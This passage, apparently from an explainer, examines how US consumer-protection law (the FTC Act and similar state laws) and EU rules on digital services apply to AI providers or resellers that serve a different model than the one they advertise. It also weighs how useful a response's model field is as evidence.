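General consumer law may be more useful. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, which include statements and omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. A reseller that charges for GPT-5 but supplies a small open-weight model would fairly clearly violate the Act. A provider that says in its terms that several models may answer has a much better defence, though a notice buried in a long document may not make up for a misleading label on the screen.

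Only the government can enforce that Act, but many states have similar laws that let customers sue. A customer would have to show what the company promised and which model answered. Saved responses with a model field could show which model answered, but a customer's impression that the answers had become worse probably could not.

EU law also limits changes to digital services that consumers use under a continuing contract. If a change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service working as agreed, the contract must allow it for a valid reason, and the company must explain it clearly and not charge extra. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the company generally has to give advance notice, and the consumer can end the contract within 30 days.

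These rules fit the permanent replacement of a retired model better than a fallback for a single message. A provider could argue that switching models was always part of the service it sold. The rules also protect consumers rather than businesses, so a company that used Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's API would have to rely mainly on its contract.

Under these laws, a provider takes on more legal risk by naming a specific model than by using a vague product name. If a response names Claude Opus 5.5 and another model wrote it, the customer can point to a false statement instead of arguing about what the product name implied. The model field is therefore better evidence of the model served than its technical security suggests, at least when the provider has a reputation and money to lose. An anonymous reseller has much less reason to worry about losing either.
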